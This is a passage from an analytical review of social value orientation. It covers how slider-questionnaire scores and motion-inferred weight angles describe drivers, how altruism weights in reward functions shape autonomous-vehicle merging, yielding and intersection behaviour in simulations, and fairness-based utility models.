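If someone follows the utility formula exactly, with one fixed weight angle φ, we can calculate their slider score from the endpoints of the six lines, which Murphy and colleagues list. Utility changes steadily along a straight line, so this person always picks an endpoint, unless φ makes every point on the line equally good. On item 6, for example, choosing (85, 85) over (100, 50) gives them 15 less and the other person 35 more, so they choose it when tan φ is above 15/35, or φ is above 23.2°.

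Each item has one switching angle like this, so there are only seven possible scores:

| Weight angle | Choice that changes at the lower limit | Slider score |
|---|---|---|
| Below −23.2° | | −16.26° |
| −23.2° to 0° | Item 2, from (85, 15) to (100, 50) | −7.82° |
| 0° to 22.4° | Item 1, from (85, 15) to (85, 85) | 7.82° |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | Item 4, from (85, 15) to (50, 100) | 28.6° |
| 23.2° to 45° | Item 6, from (100, 50) to (85, 85) | 37.09° |
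| 45° to 66.8° | Item 5, from (100, 50) to (50, 100) | 52.91° |
| Above 66.8° | Item 3, from (85, 85) to (50, 100) | 61.39° |

Murphy and colleagues derive six of these scores for their ideal types. The seventh, 28.6°, belongs to a band less than one degree wide.

Drivers with weight angles φ of 5° and 20° both score 7.82° on the questionnaire, so the score can at best give a planner a range for φ. A driver at 20° would lose 2 seconds to save another driver 8 seconds, because that takes an angle of only 14.0°, but a planner that used 7.82° as φ would predict that this driver would refuse.

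The steps also exaggerate some differences. Someone with a weight angle of 24° scores more than 29° higher than someone at 22°, but the same as someone at 44°. If people's weight angles were spread evenly between 0° and 45°, about half would score 7.82° and nearly all the rest would score 37.09°. The clusters near 8° and 35° in the Dutch data therefore don't show that there are two kinds of people.

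Real answers don't fit the formula this neatly. Murphy and colleagues also worked out how each respondent ranked the four payoff points, and 13% ranked them prosocial, individualistic, competitive, altruistic. No weight angle produces that order, because preferring the prosocial point to the individualistic one requires an angle above 23.2° and preferring the competitive point to the altruistic one requires an angle below 22.4°. The limits are close enough that a small mistake by the respondent could explain any one case, but it would be odd for 13% of the sample to have angles so close to the same value. Some of these people probably have no weight angle that a planner could use.

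### Whose seconds count double?

An angle also depends on the units of the two payoffs. In the merging example, the threshold is 20.6° when both drivers' seconds count equally. If the lane driver thinks the merging driver is in a hurry and counts each of that driver's seconds double, the benefit of opening the gap rises from 8 to 16, and the threshold falls to 10.6°.

A lane driver with an angle of 15° would then open the gap. A planner that counts everyone's seconds equally would infer an angle of at least 20.6° and overestimate how much this driver cares about other people in general.

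Multiplying the other driver's payoff by a constant divides the tangent of the inferred angle by the same constant. If a driver's motion gives an angle of 45° when both drivers' seconds count equally, it gives 26.6° when the other driver's seconds count double and 18.4° when they count triple. The same driving can therefore be classified as perfectly prosocial or as closer to individualist, depending on the scaling.

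The slider has a milder version of this problem. A respondent who imagines that the stranger is poor may give the stranger's francs twice as much weight, but every respondent sees the same amounts of money. On the road, the engineer chooses the units along with the reward function, and those units may not suit every kind of encounter. Zhao and colleagues write that driving research still lacks a measure of social preference that applies across scenarios.

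### A trait that changes in three seconds

People's scores on the slider questionnaire correlate at 0.58 with their scores four years later. But in the recorded merge that Schwarting and colleagues analyse, the lane driver's estimated orientation went from egoistic to prosocial in three seconds, then back to egoistic after the merge.

The planner predicted better with an angle that it kept updating than with the best fixed angle for each merge, which suggests that at least part of what it estimates changes from moment to moment. Drivers could still have a lasting trait. A considerate driver might average 40° over a year of merges, even if the estimates swing widely around that figure in each one.

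To compare drivers, Schwarting and colleagues averaged each driver's estimates over the whole interaction. This smooths out the swings within a merge, but the average still depends on conditions during that merge, such as traffic speed. Finding the trait would require observing the same people in several merges and calculating a test–retest correlation, as psychologists do for questionnaires.

### Why merging drivers look competitive

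When Schwarting and colleagues compared these averages, merging drivers looked more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the P value doesn't measure how big it is.

Personality is an unlikely explanation too. Almost everyone on a highway came in from a ramp, so the driver in the lane was probably merging recently. Personality could still play a small part if, for example, competitive drivers move to the faster lanes early and leave more patient people beside the ramp. Schwarting and colleagues seem to attribute the result mainly to the situation, since they suggest that a self-driving car could also become more competitive while merging.

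A driver already in the lane can make room or carry on, but a merging driver has to take space from another driver before the ramp ends.

If the reward function leaves out that urgency, an ordinary driver can look hostile. Suppose a merging driver accelerates hard and cuts in, which delays the lane driver by 4 seconds. If the function counts only time and comfort, the merging driver ends up 1 second worse off than if they had waited. Under the formula, only someone with an angle below −14.0° would do this, so the planner infers that the driver is competitive.

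Now suppose that waiting would have meant stopping at the end of the ramp, which the driver dislikes as much as losing 10 seconds. Cutting in actually leaves them 9 seconds better off, and anyone with an angle below 66.0° would do it, including someone who wants the largest joint gain. Adding the end of the ramp to the reward function would fix most of this error. But a reward function shared by all drivers would still leave out how late each one is and how much they dread stopping on a ramp.

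Inattention can also distort the estimate. Drivers who haven't seen the other car behave like egoists whatever their orientation, because they can't consider a delay they don't know they are causing. When they notice the car and brake, their estimated angle rises. This may have happened with the lane driver in the recorded merge. But inattention alone should produce angles near 0°, so it doesn't easily explain why merging drivers look competitive.

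Right of way could make merging drivers look either more or less considerate than lane drivers. They would look more considerate if they gave way to the cars already on the highway, which is the opposite of the finding. However, all 92 merges were into congested traffic, and in slow traffic many drivers take turns, letting one car in and then closing the gap. A lane driver who follows this custom looks prosocial and then egoistic, while the merging driver who takes their turn may look competitive, even though both are following the same rule.

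Role and urgency fit the finding best, because they affect merging drivers as a group. Researchers could test this by following the same people in both roles. If someone looked competitive while merging and prosocial ten minutes later when already in the lane, the difference would have to come from the situation.

### Measured orientation at a pedestrian crossing

Schwarting and colleagues argue that a car has to estimate people's social value orientation because people can't communicate it directly. They cite research on nonverbal communication to support their claim that people already estimate one another's orientation from actions and social cues. A car's motion carries much less information than a face or a voice, so a more relevant test is whether people with different questionnaire scores behave differently in traffic.

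In *Who goes first?*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with 32 pairs of people. They connected a driving simulator to a virtual-reality laboratory for pedestrians, so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet at a crossing without danger. They also measured psychological traits, including social value orientation and sensation seeking (a taste for intense experiences).

At unmarked crossings, motion cues influenced who went first more than these traits did. This agrees with the merging experiment in Delft, where an advantage of a few metres usually decided who went first. Orientation may still have had an effect. With 32 drivers, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, and the slider's correlation with a single choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma was only 0.239.

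The related paper *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* points to another problem with inferring an angle. It compares four game-theoretic models using data from 32 driver–pedestrian pairs in linked simulators. A model based on behavioural game theory, which allows for imperfect strategic reasoning, predicted the outcomes best. Its error was 70% lower than the baseline's at marked crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones.

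The 2019 planner assumes a Nash equilibrium when it infers a driver's angle. If drivers on highways also depart from that equilibrium, the departure will distort the estimated angle, because the angle is the only driver parameter the planner adjusts. The planner could then misclassify someone who reasons badly about what the other car will do as selfish or generous.

### Slider scores and speeding in three places

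Speeding saves the driver time but puts other people at risk, so a driver's orientation might affect it. Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Social values behind the wheel*, gave the slider to 361 drivers in the West Midlands of England, 468 in Athens and 118 in Valencia. Their average scores were 28.0°, 29.5° and 29.8°, all close to the Dutch panel's 28.4°.

In the online survey, each driver saw 24 to 32 road scenes and rated how likely they would be to break the speed limit, on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The scenes varied in traffic, road layout, speed limit and whether there was a speed camera. The drivers also reported their habits, such as how often they ignored speed limits or let pedestrians cross.

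The study's statistical model includes the slider score only as a moderator, which changes how strongly other factors, such as traffic or past habits, are associated with speeding. It doesn't directly estimate whether people with higher scores say they would speed less. The table lists these changes for every factor where at least one was statistically significant, with non-significant figures in brackets.

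| Factor | West Midlands | Athens | Valencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of speeding | −0.495 | 0.152 | (0.045) |
| Deliberate violations | −0.245 | (0.016) | (−0.207) |
| Courteous driving | 0.252 | 0.073 | (0.052) |
| Driving experience | 0.246 | −0.060 | −0.210 |
| Hours driven per week | (0.089) | 0.109 | (−0.191) |
| Past crashes | (0.124) | 0.140 | 0.496 |
| Being male | −0.191 | (−0.013) | (−0.082) |
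| High traffic | −0.061 | (−0.020) | (−0.063) |
| Barrier between directions | −0.083 | (0.008) | (0.011) |
| 50 km/h limit | Not included | (−0.038) | −0.196 |

A negative figure means that the factor is associated with less stated speeding, or with a smaller increase in it, among drivers with higher slider scores. The figures are in the units of an ordered probit model, which treats each rating as a cut-off on a hidden scale of willingness to speed. Speed cameras had an average effect of −0.535 in the West Midlands, which would lower a driver's chance of rating a scene at or above a given rating from 50% to about 30%.

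The largest effect of orientation in the West Midlands is on the habit of speeding. Take a driver who is one unit above average on that habit and would otherwise have a 50% chance of giving such a rating. Using only the habit and its interaction with the slider score, the chances become:

| Slider score | West Midlands | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below average | 86% | 67% |
| Average | 72% | 73% |
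| One unit above average | 54% | 77% |

(The size of the figures suggests that one unit of the slider score is a standard deviation, or about 14°.)

In the West Midlands, habitual speeders with higher slider scores seem to hold back more in the scenes, as one would expect if they cared more about others, but in Athens they hold back slightly less. The association with driving experience also changes sign between the two places. These differences are large given that the two groups of drivers have nearly the same average slider scores.

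Kalantari and colleagues suggest that prosocial drivers in Athens may show consideration by keeping up with traffic, even when that means speeding. They didn't ask drivers what other people do or expect, so this is only a guess. If so, the same trait leads to slower driving in one place and faster driving in another. A planner would then need to know the local customs to infer the trait from someone's speed.

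The results for courteous driving are also hard to explain with a single concern for others. Drivers who said they let pedestrians cross and helped people overtake reported more speeding in both the West Midlands and Athens, and the link was stronger among people with higher slider scores. Some people may pick higher numbers on every rating scale. Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully capture such differences in how people answer.

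The slider scores are another reason to be careful with the West Midlands results, which are the clearest of the three. The scores range from −28.21° to 68.49°, but complete answers to the six standard items can only produce scores from −16.26° to 61.39°. Missing answers or a scoring error could explain this, and the published range doesn't show how many people it affects. The Valencia sample is small, so its mostly insignificant results don't show that orientation is irrelevant there.

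The drivers also only stated what they would do. Kalantari and colleagues cite earlier transport studies with similar limits, which found that prosocial people were more willing to fund public transport and that orientation and trust shaped carpooling preferences. People have time to think about such decisions, whereas a driver has a few seconds to decide whether to let somebody in.

### Comparing motion with questionnaires

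*Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares numbers inferred from motion with drivers' own answers, but it doesn't measure social value orientation. It models how drivers communicate through the way they drive. "Pride" is how much a driver's motion reveals about their determination to change lanes. "Prejudice" is roughly how much the other driver's motion reveals about their determination not to yield.

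The researchers paired 10 drivers on two linked simulators and recreated merging scenes from the Highway 101 recordings. After each scene, the drivers rated on a ten-point scale how clearly they had expressed their intent and how well they had understood the other driver. They also rated the other driver's road rage and their trust in that driver. Unlike the slider, which is meant to describe a person, these ratings describe a single encounter.

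Drivers with higher pride rated themselves as clearer, but only when pride was fairly low. In that range, pride explained 71% of the variation in the ratings (p = 0.07). Prejudice explained 12% of the variation in how well drivers thought they had understood the other driver (p = 0.08). Li and colleagues call both correlations significant, although neither meets the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

The 71% is weaker evidence than it looks because, assuming a standard test, that figure and a p-value of 0.07 imply only about five data points. In a larger model that also included road rage, expression was more clearly linked to road rage (p = 0.003) than to pride (p = 0.07).

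In the same paper, Li and colleagues used 40 recorded lane changes to estimate how much each driver valued expressing their intent. The average weight was −0.141 in the 24 lane changes that drivers had to make and −0.184 in the 16 that they chose to make. The difference of 0.043 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.065, so these recordings can't show whether the urgency of having to change lanes affects this preference.

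### What a direct comparison would take

A search found no study that gives drivers the Slider Measure and also infers their weight angles from how they drive. Such a study would need more than one merge per driver, because the same driver's estimated angle may vary from merge to merge. For example, if drivers' long-run average angles had a standard deviation of 20°, and each driver's estimates varied around their own average with a standard deviation of 30°, only 400/(400 + 900), or 31%, of the variance in single-merge estimates would reflect lasting differences between drivers.

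The slider is also noisy, with a reliability of about 0.79 over a week. Even if both methods measured the same trait, their correlation with one merge per driver would be only about √(0.31 × 0.79), or 0.49. With ten merges per driver, it would rise to about 0.80. A weak correlation would therefore be good evidence that the methods measure different things after ten merges per driver, but not after one.

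The researchers would also need to put each driver in both roles, opposite a programmed car so that everyone faced the same behaviour. They might want to add the Ring Measure, which is less reliable than the slider but can distinguish a weight angle of 5° from one of 20°.

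## What happens when a vehicle or robot is given its own altruism weight?

Engineers who set a car's own altruism weight need to know how the car drives at each setting and who gains or loses time. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations in which the other drivers and pedestrians follow fixed rules.

### Putting the angle in the reward

*Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* trained simulated cars to respond to a pedestrian who may want to cross the road. The training reward is the usual weighted sum, cos φ × car's reward + sin φ × pedestrian's reward.

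The car's reward includes 40 for reaching the end of the road, −100 for a collision, and −4 to make it hurry. The pedestrian's reward is higher the faster they cross in front of the car. That reward is lower if the car is very close, because stopping right next to someone could frighten them.

The trained neural network takes the car's speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity as input and outputs an acceleration. It doesn't calculate anyone's reward while driving, whereas the 2019 planner has to solve a game every time it replans.

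This makes decisions quick, but the angle is fixed in advance because each angle needs its own network. The 2019 planner, by contrast, can change the car's angle from one plan to the next. The researchers hope to use a single network that takes the angle as an input, so that the car's style could vary continuously.

Setting a high angle doesn't guarantee considerate driving either. When the researchers trained the cars with a realistic, cautious pedestrian, all of them became aggressive, even those with angles close to 90°. The pedestrian tended to hold back, so the cars had little chance to learn that letting someone cross was rewarded. The researchers fixed this by training the cars with a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training and with the cautious one for the second half.

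They then compared cars at 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. In the example encounters, the car at 0° sped up to keep the pedestrian from crossing, while the car at 80° slowed down early to let them go first. The average closest distance between car and pedestrian also grew with the angle.

The tests included 1,000 encounters with the cautious pedestrian and 1,000 with one who crossed without looking. None of the cars hit anyone, but after 1,000 encounters without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would be far too high for a real street. A delivery robot on a pavement could use the same kind of reward, although these tests covered only a car and a single pedestrian on a straight road.

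### Four autonomous cars and one merge

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a highway with four autonomous cars and 20 human-driven ones, where one vehicle has to merge from a ramp. They split the altruism weight in two, using a second angle θ:

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × (sin θ × autonomous cars' reward + cos θ × human drivers' reward)

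They call concern for human drivers "sympathy" and concern for other autonomous cars "cooperation". They separate the two because autonomous cars with the same angle will return a favour, but human drivers may not. When θ is 90°, the autonomous cars give weight to one another but none to human drivers. When θ is 45°, both groups get equal weight. If φ is also 45°, a car weights its own reward by about 0.71 and each group's by 0.5.

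The researchers trained the cars on 15,000 simulated episodes and tested them on 2,000 new ones. The table shows how often the merge failed:

| Autonomous cars on the highway | Merging vehicle | Failed merges |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish | Human-driven | Most |
| All with cooperation only | Human-driven | Most |
| One with sympathy and cooperation | Human-driven | 74.4% |
| All with sympathy and cooperation | Human-driven | 12.2% |
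| All selfish | Autonomous | More than a third |

The crash rates are nearly the same as the failure rates (74.5% in the third row and 12.8% in the fourth). In this simulator, a vehicle that can't merge also can't stop, so it hits the barrier at the end of the ramp.

Two design choices make altruism look especially useful here. The researchers chose starting positions in which no single autonomous car could clear the way, so the 74.4% doesn't show that a lone considerate car would be useless on a real highway. The bonus for a successful merge is also much larger than anything else in the reward, and it counts only in the altruistic terms, so a selfish car isn't rewarded for making room.

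The cars still had to learn to coordinate without telling each other their plans, which isn't easy. In one episode, an autonomous car slowed down and moved left to make room for the merging vehicle. A human driver was blocking its new lane, so it moved back to the right while the other autonomous cars sped up to help.

To find the best φ, the researchers trained cars at many angles from 0° to 90° and chose the angle with the lowest average of the crash rate and the failed-merge rate. An intermediate angle did better than either extreme. Averaging the two rates treats a failed merge as being as bad as a crash. That would be strange on a real road, where a failed merge may only mean waiting, but it makes little difference in the simulator, where nearly every failed merge is also a crash.

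A car that brakes to make room slows the cars behind it. But both the human-driven and the autonomous cars travelled further on average than when the autonomous cars were selfish. The drivers directly behind the braking car may still have travelled less far, which the average would not show.

In a separate test, telling the cars which of their neighbours were autonomous also reduced failed merges from 5.0% to 3.8% and crashes from 10.4% to 8.9%. Crashes were more than twice as common as failed merges, so many of them must have had other causes. Even with this information, the cars crashed in about one of every 11 episodes, each lasting 18 seconds, so they are far from ready for the road.

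Once trained, the network makes decisions quickly. According to the 2022 journal version by Toghi and colleagues, a training run takes about 11 hours, but afterwards it takes 18 milliseconds to choose actions for all four cars on a data-centre chip, or about 198 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

### One merging car at three angles

In *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024), the merging car is the considerate one. Its own reward is for going fast, but no faster than the car it will end up behind. The surrounding drivers' reward is higher if the merging car picks a large gap, stays near the middle, and goes at least as fast as the car behind it. The table shows its results in 100 simulated merges at each angle, where a "conflict" means somebody had to brake hard.

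| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Less than 10 s from hitting the car ahead | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Less than 10 s from being hit from behind | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Far from the middle of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

The selfish car tended to cut in front of faster traffic. The altruistic car merged too fast behind the car ahead and sometimes had to brake hard. The car at 45° had the fewest conflicts, although 100 merges is a small sample. The difference between 9% and 2% is borderline significant (p = 0.06), and the difference between 2% and 7% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

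The trained behaviour of the selfish and altruistic cars doesn't simply follow from their angles. The selfish car merged more slowly than the other two, even though its own reward includes speed. Matching the speed of traffic is good for everyone, so by these measures a car at 0° would lose very little by moving to 45°. The altruistic car was the worst at staying in the middle of the gap, even though the other drivers want it to do so.

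Part of the reason may be that training gives less weight to later rewards. Poots's car makes ten decisions a second, and each reward counts 1% less for every step before it arrives. Suppose opening a gap delays a car by 3 seconds right away and saves another driver 8 seconds, but the saving comes five seconds later. In training, the 8 seconds count as only 4.8, which raises the threshold for opening the gap from 20.6° to 31.8°. A car at 25° would open the gap without this discount but not with it.

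### Swapping places at an intersection

A queue makes it easier to see which cars gain and lose time. In *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences* (2019), Buckman, Pierson and colleagues simulated a four-way intersection where a central computer gives cars time slots in order of arrival. The computer then swaps adjacent cars in the queue only if the swap increases both cars' utility under the formula, which counts waiting time as a negative payoff.

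If a swap would make the front car wait 3 seconds longer and save the car behind it 8 seconds, the front car accepts at any angle above 20.6°, just as in the highway merge. At 45°, it accepts any swap that reduces the two cars' total wait. At 0°, it accepts only if the swap doesn't delay it, for example because another car is already blocking its path.

| Policy | Average wait | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
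| Order of arrival | 5.25 s | |
| Swaps, all cars selfish | 4.94 s | 6% |
| Swaps, mixed angles | 4.43 s | 16% |
| Swaps, all cars prosocial | 4.07 s | 22% |

Waits also became more equal as the share of prosocial cars grew. In mixed traffic, the selfish cars gained more than the prosocial ones, but the prosocial cars didn't lose much.

When the researchers set every vehicle to prosocial, the swaps in crossing order made many human drivers wait longer. A human driver's turn can't be predicted, so the computer has to reserve the whole intersection for them, whereas it reserves only the planned path for an autonomous car. Letting the autonomous car go first therefore tends to save more time.

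Those drivers never agreed to wait. The computer used an angle of 45° for them, but a driver whose true angle is 10° would refuse to lose 3 seconds to save somebody else 8 seconds. The rule that both sides must benefit protects people only if the computer uses their true angles.

### Counting everyone on the road

A car that brakes to let somebody in also delays the cars behind it. Suppose that opening a gap delays the car by 3 seconds, saves the merging driver 8 seconds, and delays each of four following cars by 2 seconds. If the car's planner counts only the merging driver's time as the benefit to others, the car opens the gap at any SVO angle above 20.6°. If the planner also counts the following cars, the net benefit to others is zero (8 − 8 = 0), so the car keeps the gap closed at any angle below 90°.

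In economics, the marginal social cost of one more car on a road includes both the car's own travel time and the delay it causes everyone else. Suppose that a main road takes 10 minutes plus 0.01 minutes for each car on it, and a back road always takes 25 minutes. With 1,000 cars on the main road, each trip takes 20 minutes. One more car delays the other 1,000 by 0.01 minutes each, or 10 minutes in total. Adding that delay to the car's own 20-minute trip gives a marginal social cost of about 30 minutes.

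A selfish driver takes the main road because it takes 20 minutes and the back road takes 25. A driver at 45° who counts everyone takes the back road, because driving on the main road would also delay other people by 10 minutes in total, for a combined 30 minutes. This driver loses 5 minutes, while each of the other people saves only 0.6 seconds, which is too little to notice.

This helps anyone only if enough drivers do it. If 2,000 selfish drivers use the two roads, 1,500 take the main road, and both routes take 25 minutes. If 500 drivers become considerate and take the back road, the 1,500 selfish drivers still take the main road, and both routes still take 25 minutes. With 1,000 considerate drivers, the main road takes only 20 minutes, but only the selfish drivers benefit.

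*Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (Wang, 2024) simulates traffic effects on a smaller scale. An autonomous car follows a human driver whose speeds were recorded on Highway 55 in Minnesota, and three simulated human drivers follow the autonomous car. The autonomous car's own goal is to save energy by accelerating and braking as little as possible, and its altruistic goal is to help the car directly behind it stay close to 30 m/s.

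| | 5.7° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous car's energy measure | 445.5 | 467.8 | 477.6 |
| Average speed of first car behind | 9.81 m/s | 9.85 m/s | 10.44 m/s |
| Average speed of second car behind | 10.03 m/s | 10.06 m/s | 10.63 m/s |
| Average speed of third car behind | 10.32 m/s | 10.35 m/s | 10.89 m/s |

Moving from 5.7° to 45° raises the energy measure by 5% and saves the next driver about half a second per kilometre. Moving from 45° to 90° raises it by only another 2% but saves nearly 6 seconds per kilometre, so 45° is a poor compromise in this case.

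The two goals are in different units, so 45° doesn't have its usual meaning of maximising joint gain. Wang used 5.7° instead of 0° for the "egoistic" car because the energy term could be much smaller than the others. The drivers average about 10 m/s against a target of 30 m/s, and the penalty for the shortfall outweighs the car's own energy term even at 5.7°.

The next driver's average speed over the whole trip rises by less than 0.5%, but the benefits look much greater in the 30 seconds when the cars are slowing down for a red light. In those 30 seconds, that driver's average speed is 62% higher at 45° than at 5.7°, and the energy measure is only 8% higher. The driver probably just reaches the red light sooner and waits there.

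### When both yield or both push ahead

Two very considerate drivers can each wait for the other to go, and two assertive drivers may collide. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with real people in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other controls a vehicle on a crossing path, and both can speed up or slow down at any time.

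Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for time spent changing speed. The first to cross gets another 50. A collision resets both scores to zero, then deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people, who didn't know who their partner was.

They calculated each player's angle at every moment from the state of the game, then added the two angles together. In the games with the highest combined scores, the sum quickly settled near 90°. In the lowest-scoring games without a collision, both players sped up and then slowed down, and the sum kept swinging. In games that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90°.

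The utility formula suggests why a sum of 90° works. When two angles add up to 90°, the cosine of one equals the sine of the other, so both players put the same weight on the vehicle's points and the same weight on the pedestrian's. The same outcome therefore has the highest utility for both.

For example, suppose whoever goes first gets 100 points and the other gets 50. If the vehicle is at 30° and the pedestrian at 60°, both prefer that the vehicle go first, because each values that outcome at 111.6 and the reverse at 93.3. They conflict if both are at 0°, where each wants to go first, or both are at 90°, where each wants to go second.

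The angles of two players at 45° also add up to 90°, but both players value the two orders equally, so they still need a way to break the tie. People in the study usually let the player with the better starting position and speed go first. The study calls this "advantage awareness" and lists it as one of three principles of good coordination, along with the 90° rule and making it clear early who will go first.

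The 90° rule may partly just describe good coordination. If a player who slows down gets a high angle and one who speeds up gets a low angle, a sum near 90° may mean little more than that one player yielded and the other went.

Yang and colleagues then tested five large language models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. With only a description of the task, three of the models had a higher estimated collision risk than people but were no more likely to cross first. Telling the models to avoid risk made them too timid. When the researchers gave the models the three principles instead, the same three had a lower collision risk than people and were about as likely to cross first.

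The researchers also built the principles into smaller models fast enough to play live against people. The total score in these games was nearly four times that of a baseline strategy and 43% higher than when people played each other. These gains come from all three principles together, so they don't show how much the 90° rule contributes.

### Can people exploit a considerate car?

Other drivers can exploit a car that follows the 90° rule by adapting to them. If the other driver is at 0°, the car has to move to 90° and give way, so a driver can get priority just by looking aggressive. Advantage awareness limits this by letting the car keep going when it is clearly ahead.

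The intersection system has a similar problem if owners can choose what angle their car reports. A car that reports 0° never accepts a delay but still benefits when a car reporting a higher angle lets it go first. Every owner who wants a shorter wait therefore has a reason to report 0°. If they all do, the average wait rises from 4.07 seconds to 4.94.

In simulations by Buckman and colleagues, prosocial cars in mixed traffic gained less than selfish ones but weren't greatly disadvantaged. This suggests that exploitation may not harm considerate cars much, but the simulated drivers couldn't learn that certain cars always yield and start taking advantage of them. Neither could those in the merging studies, so we can learn little from these results about what people would do after months of sharing the road with such cars.

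Making the car selfish wouldn't stop people from exploiting it either. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, even the selfish car, with an angle of 0°, stopped for a pedestrian who crossed without looking. Anyone who knows that a car will avoid a collision can step in front of it, whatever its angle. The selfish car also exploited a cautious pedestrian by speeding up to make them wait.

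### Who should choose the angle?

Passengers have a reasonable claim to choose their car's angle, because they lose time when the car yields. Wang notes that the owners of autonomous cars may have different goals. Someone on the way to hospital might want a lower angle than someone out for a drive, and a network that takes the angle as an input would make it practical to let passengers set it.

Lowering a car's angle benefits its passengers but makes other people worse off. In the two-road example, a driver who switches from 45° to 0° saves 5 minutes but delays everyone else by a total of 10 minutes. A manufacturer could set one angle for all its cars, but customers who want to arrive sooner would press it to choose a lower one, especially if a competitor's cars were more assertive.

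If a regulator tried to stop that competition by setting a minimum angle, manufacturers could easily get around the rule, because the angle has no fixed meaning without the reward function. Under a 45° minimum, a manufacturer could divide the other drivers' reward by ten and still report 45°, although its car would behave as if it were at 5.7°. A regulator would do better to limit things it can measure on the road, such as how often a car forces others to brake hard.

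### Keeping safety outside the weight

The choice of angle matters less if it can't affect basic safety. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* includes the penalty of 100 for a collision in the car's own reward, so the angle changes how much the penalty counts. It counts as 94 at 20° and 17 at 80°, and would count as 0 at 90°.

Oddly, giving more weight to a pedestrian's convenience makes the car accept a greater risk of hitting them. Suppose the car can help a pedestrian cross faster by accepting an extra 1% risk of collision. At a social value orientation of 20°, the pedestrian's reward has to rise by about 2.75 to justify that risk, but at 80° a rise of 0.18 is enough. The cars in the tests didn't hit anyone, but the reward alone doesn't rule it out.

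Poots avoids this by giving the car a penalty of 20 for any crash, whatever the car's social value orientation angle. A large enough reward could still outweigh that penalty, but it could not override the hard constraints in the 2019 planner. Under those constraints, a passenger or regulator could change the car's own angle without changing the minimum distance it plans to keep.

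## What does a single weight leave out of caring about others?

Suppose someone can split 150 points with a stranger in three ways: 100 for themselves and 50 for the stranger, 50 and 100, or 75 each. If they strictly prefer 75 each to both of the other splits, no weight angle φ describes them:

U(75, 75) = 75 cos φ + 75 sin φ

½ U(100, 50) + ½ U(50, 100) = 75 cos φ + 75 sin φ

The equal split's utility is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. At 45° all three splits tie, and at any other angle one of the unequal splits has the highest utility.

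It is ordinary to care about how your outcome compares with someone else's, but a weighted sum has no term for that comparison. For example, if two drivers have to lose 10 seconds between them, one may think it fairer for each to lose 5 than for either to lose all 10.

### How many prosocial people want equality?

The nine secondary items of the Slider Measure separate people who want equal payoffs from people who want the largest total. Each item is again a line of options, and every line passes through a point where both people get the same amount. One line runs from (100, 50) to (70, 100). Someone who wants the largest total chooses (70, 100), for a total of 170. Someone who wants equality chooses the point where each person gets 81.25, although the total is only 162.5. On three of the nine lines the total never changes, so only the other six distinguish the two motives.

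Murphy and colleagues measured how far each person's answers were from the equal splits and from the largest totals. They divided the distance from the equal splits by the sum of the two distances, which gives 0 for someone who always chooses the equal split and 1 for someone who always chooses the largest total.

Of the 79 people who answered prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to inequality aversion and 45% to joint gain, with one person exactly in the middle. The margin of error for a sample this small is about 11 percentage points, so the study can't show which motive is more common, but clearly neither is rare. (The paper also gives a median of 0.571, which can't be right if 54% of people scored below 0.5. The two figures would fit if one of them came from a reversed scale.)

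In *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006) found in two experiments that individualists, like prosocials, demand equal outcomes when people's results depend on one another. They suggest that fairness norms may override social value orientation in such situations.

### Adding equality to the formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility with separate penalties for being behind and being ahead. For two people, it is

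U = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the person is ahead)

Only one penalty applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. The lower bound rules out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments they study.

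In the opening example, the utility is 75 for 75 each, 100 − 50β for (100, 50), and 50 − 50α for (50, 100). The person prefers the equal split whenever β is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person.

Van Lange's 1999 model instead keeps a weight on the other person's payoff and adds equality as a third concern. Ackermann and colleagues give a formula of this kind:

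U = own payoff + a × other's payoff − b × difference between the two

Here the person prefers 75 each if a + 2b is above 1 and a − 2b is below 1. Someone who counts the other's points at half the value of their own (a = 0.5) needs a b above 0.25. For someone who counts both people's points equally (a = 1), any dislike of inequality (b above 0) is enough. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's model, this one also allows for people who make sacrifices for someone already better off than they are.

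*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), by McKee and colleagues, uses another definition, designed for learning agents. Each agent has a target angle for how rewards should divide between itself and the group, and it loses reward when the actual angle differs. A split of 75 each is at 45°, while (100, 50) is at 26.6°. If the penalty grows in proportion to the gap, an agent with a 45° target prefers 75 each to (100, 50) once the penalty exceeds about 1.36 points per degree. An angle of 45° therefore means equal shares under this definition, rather than the largest total, as in the usual formula.

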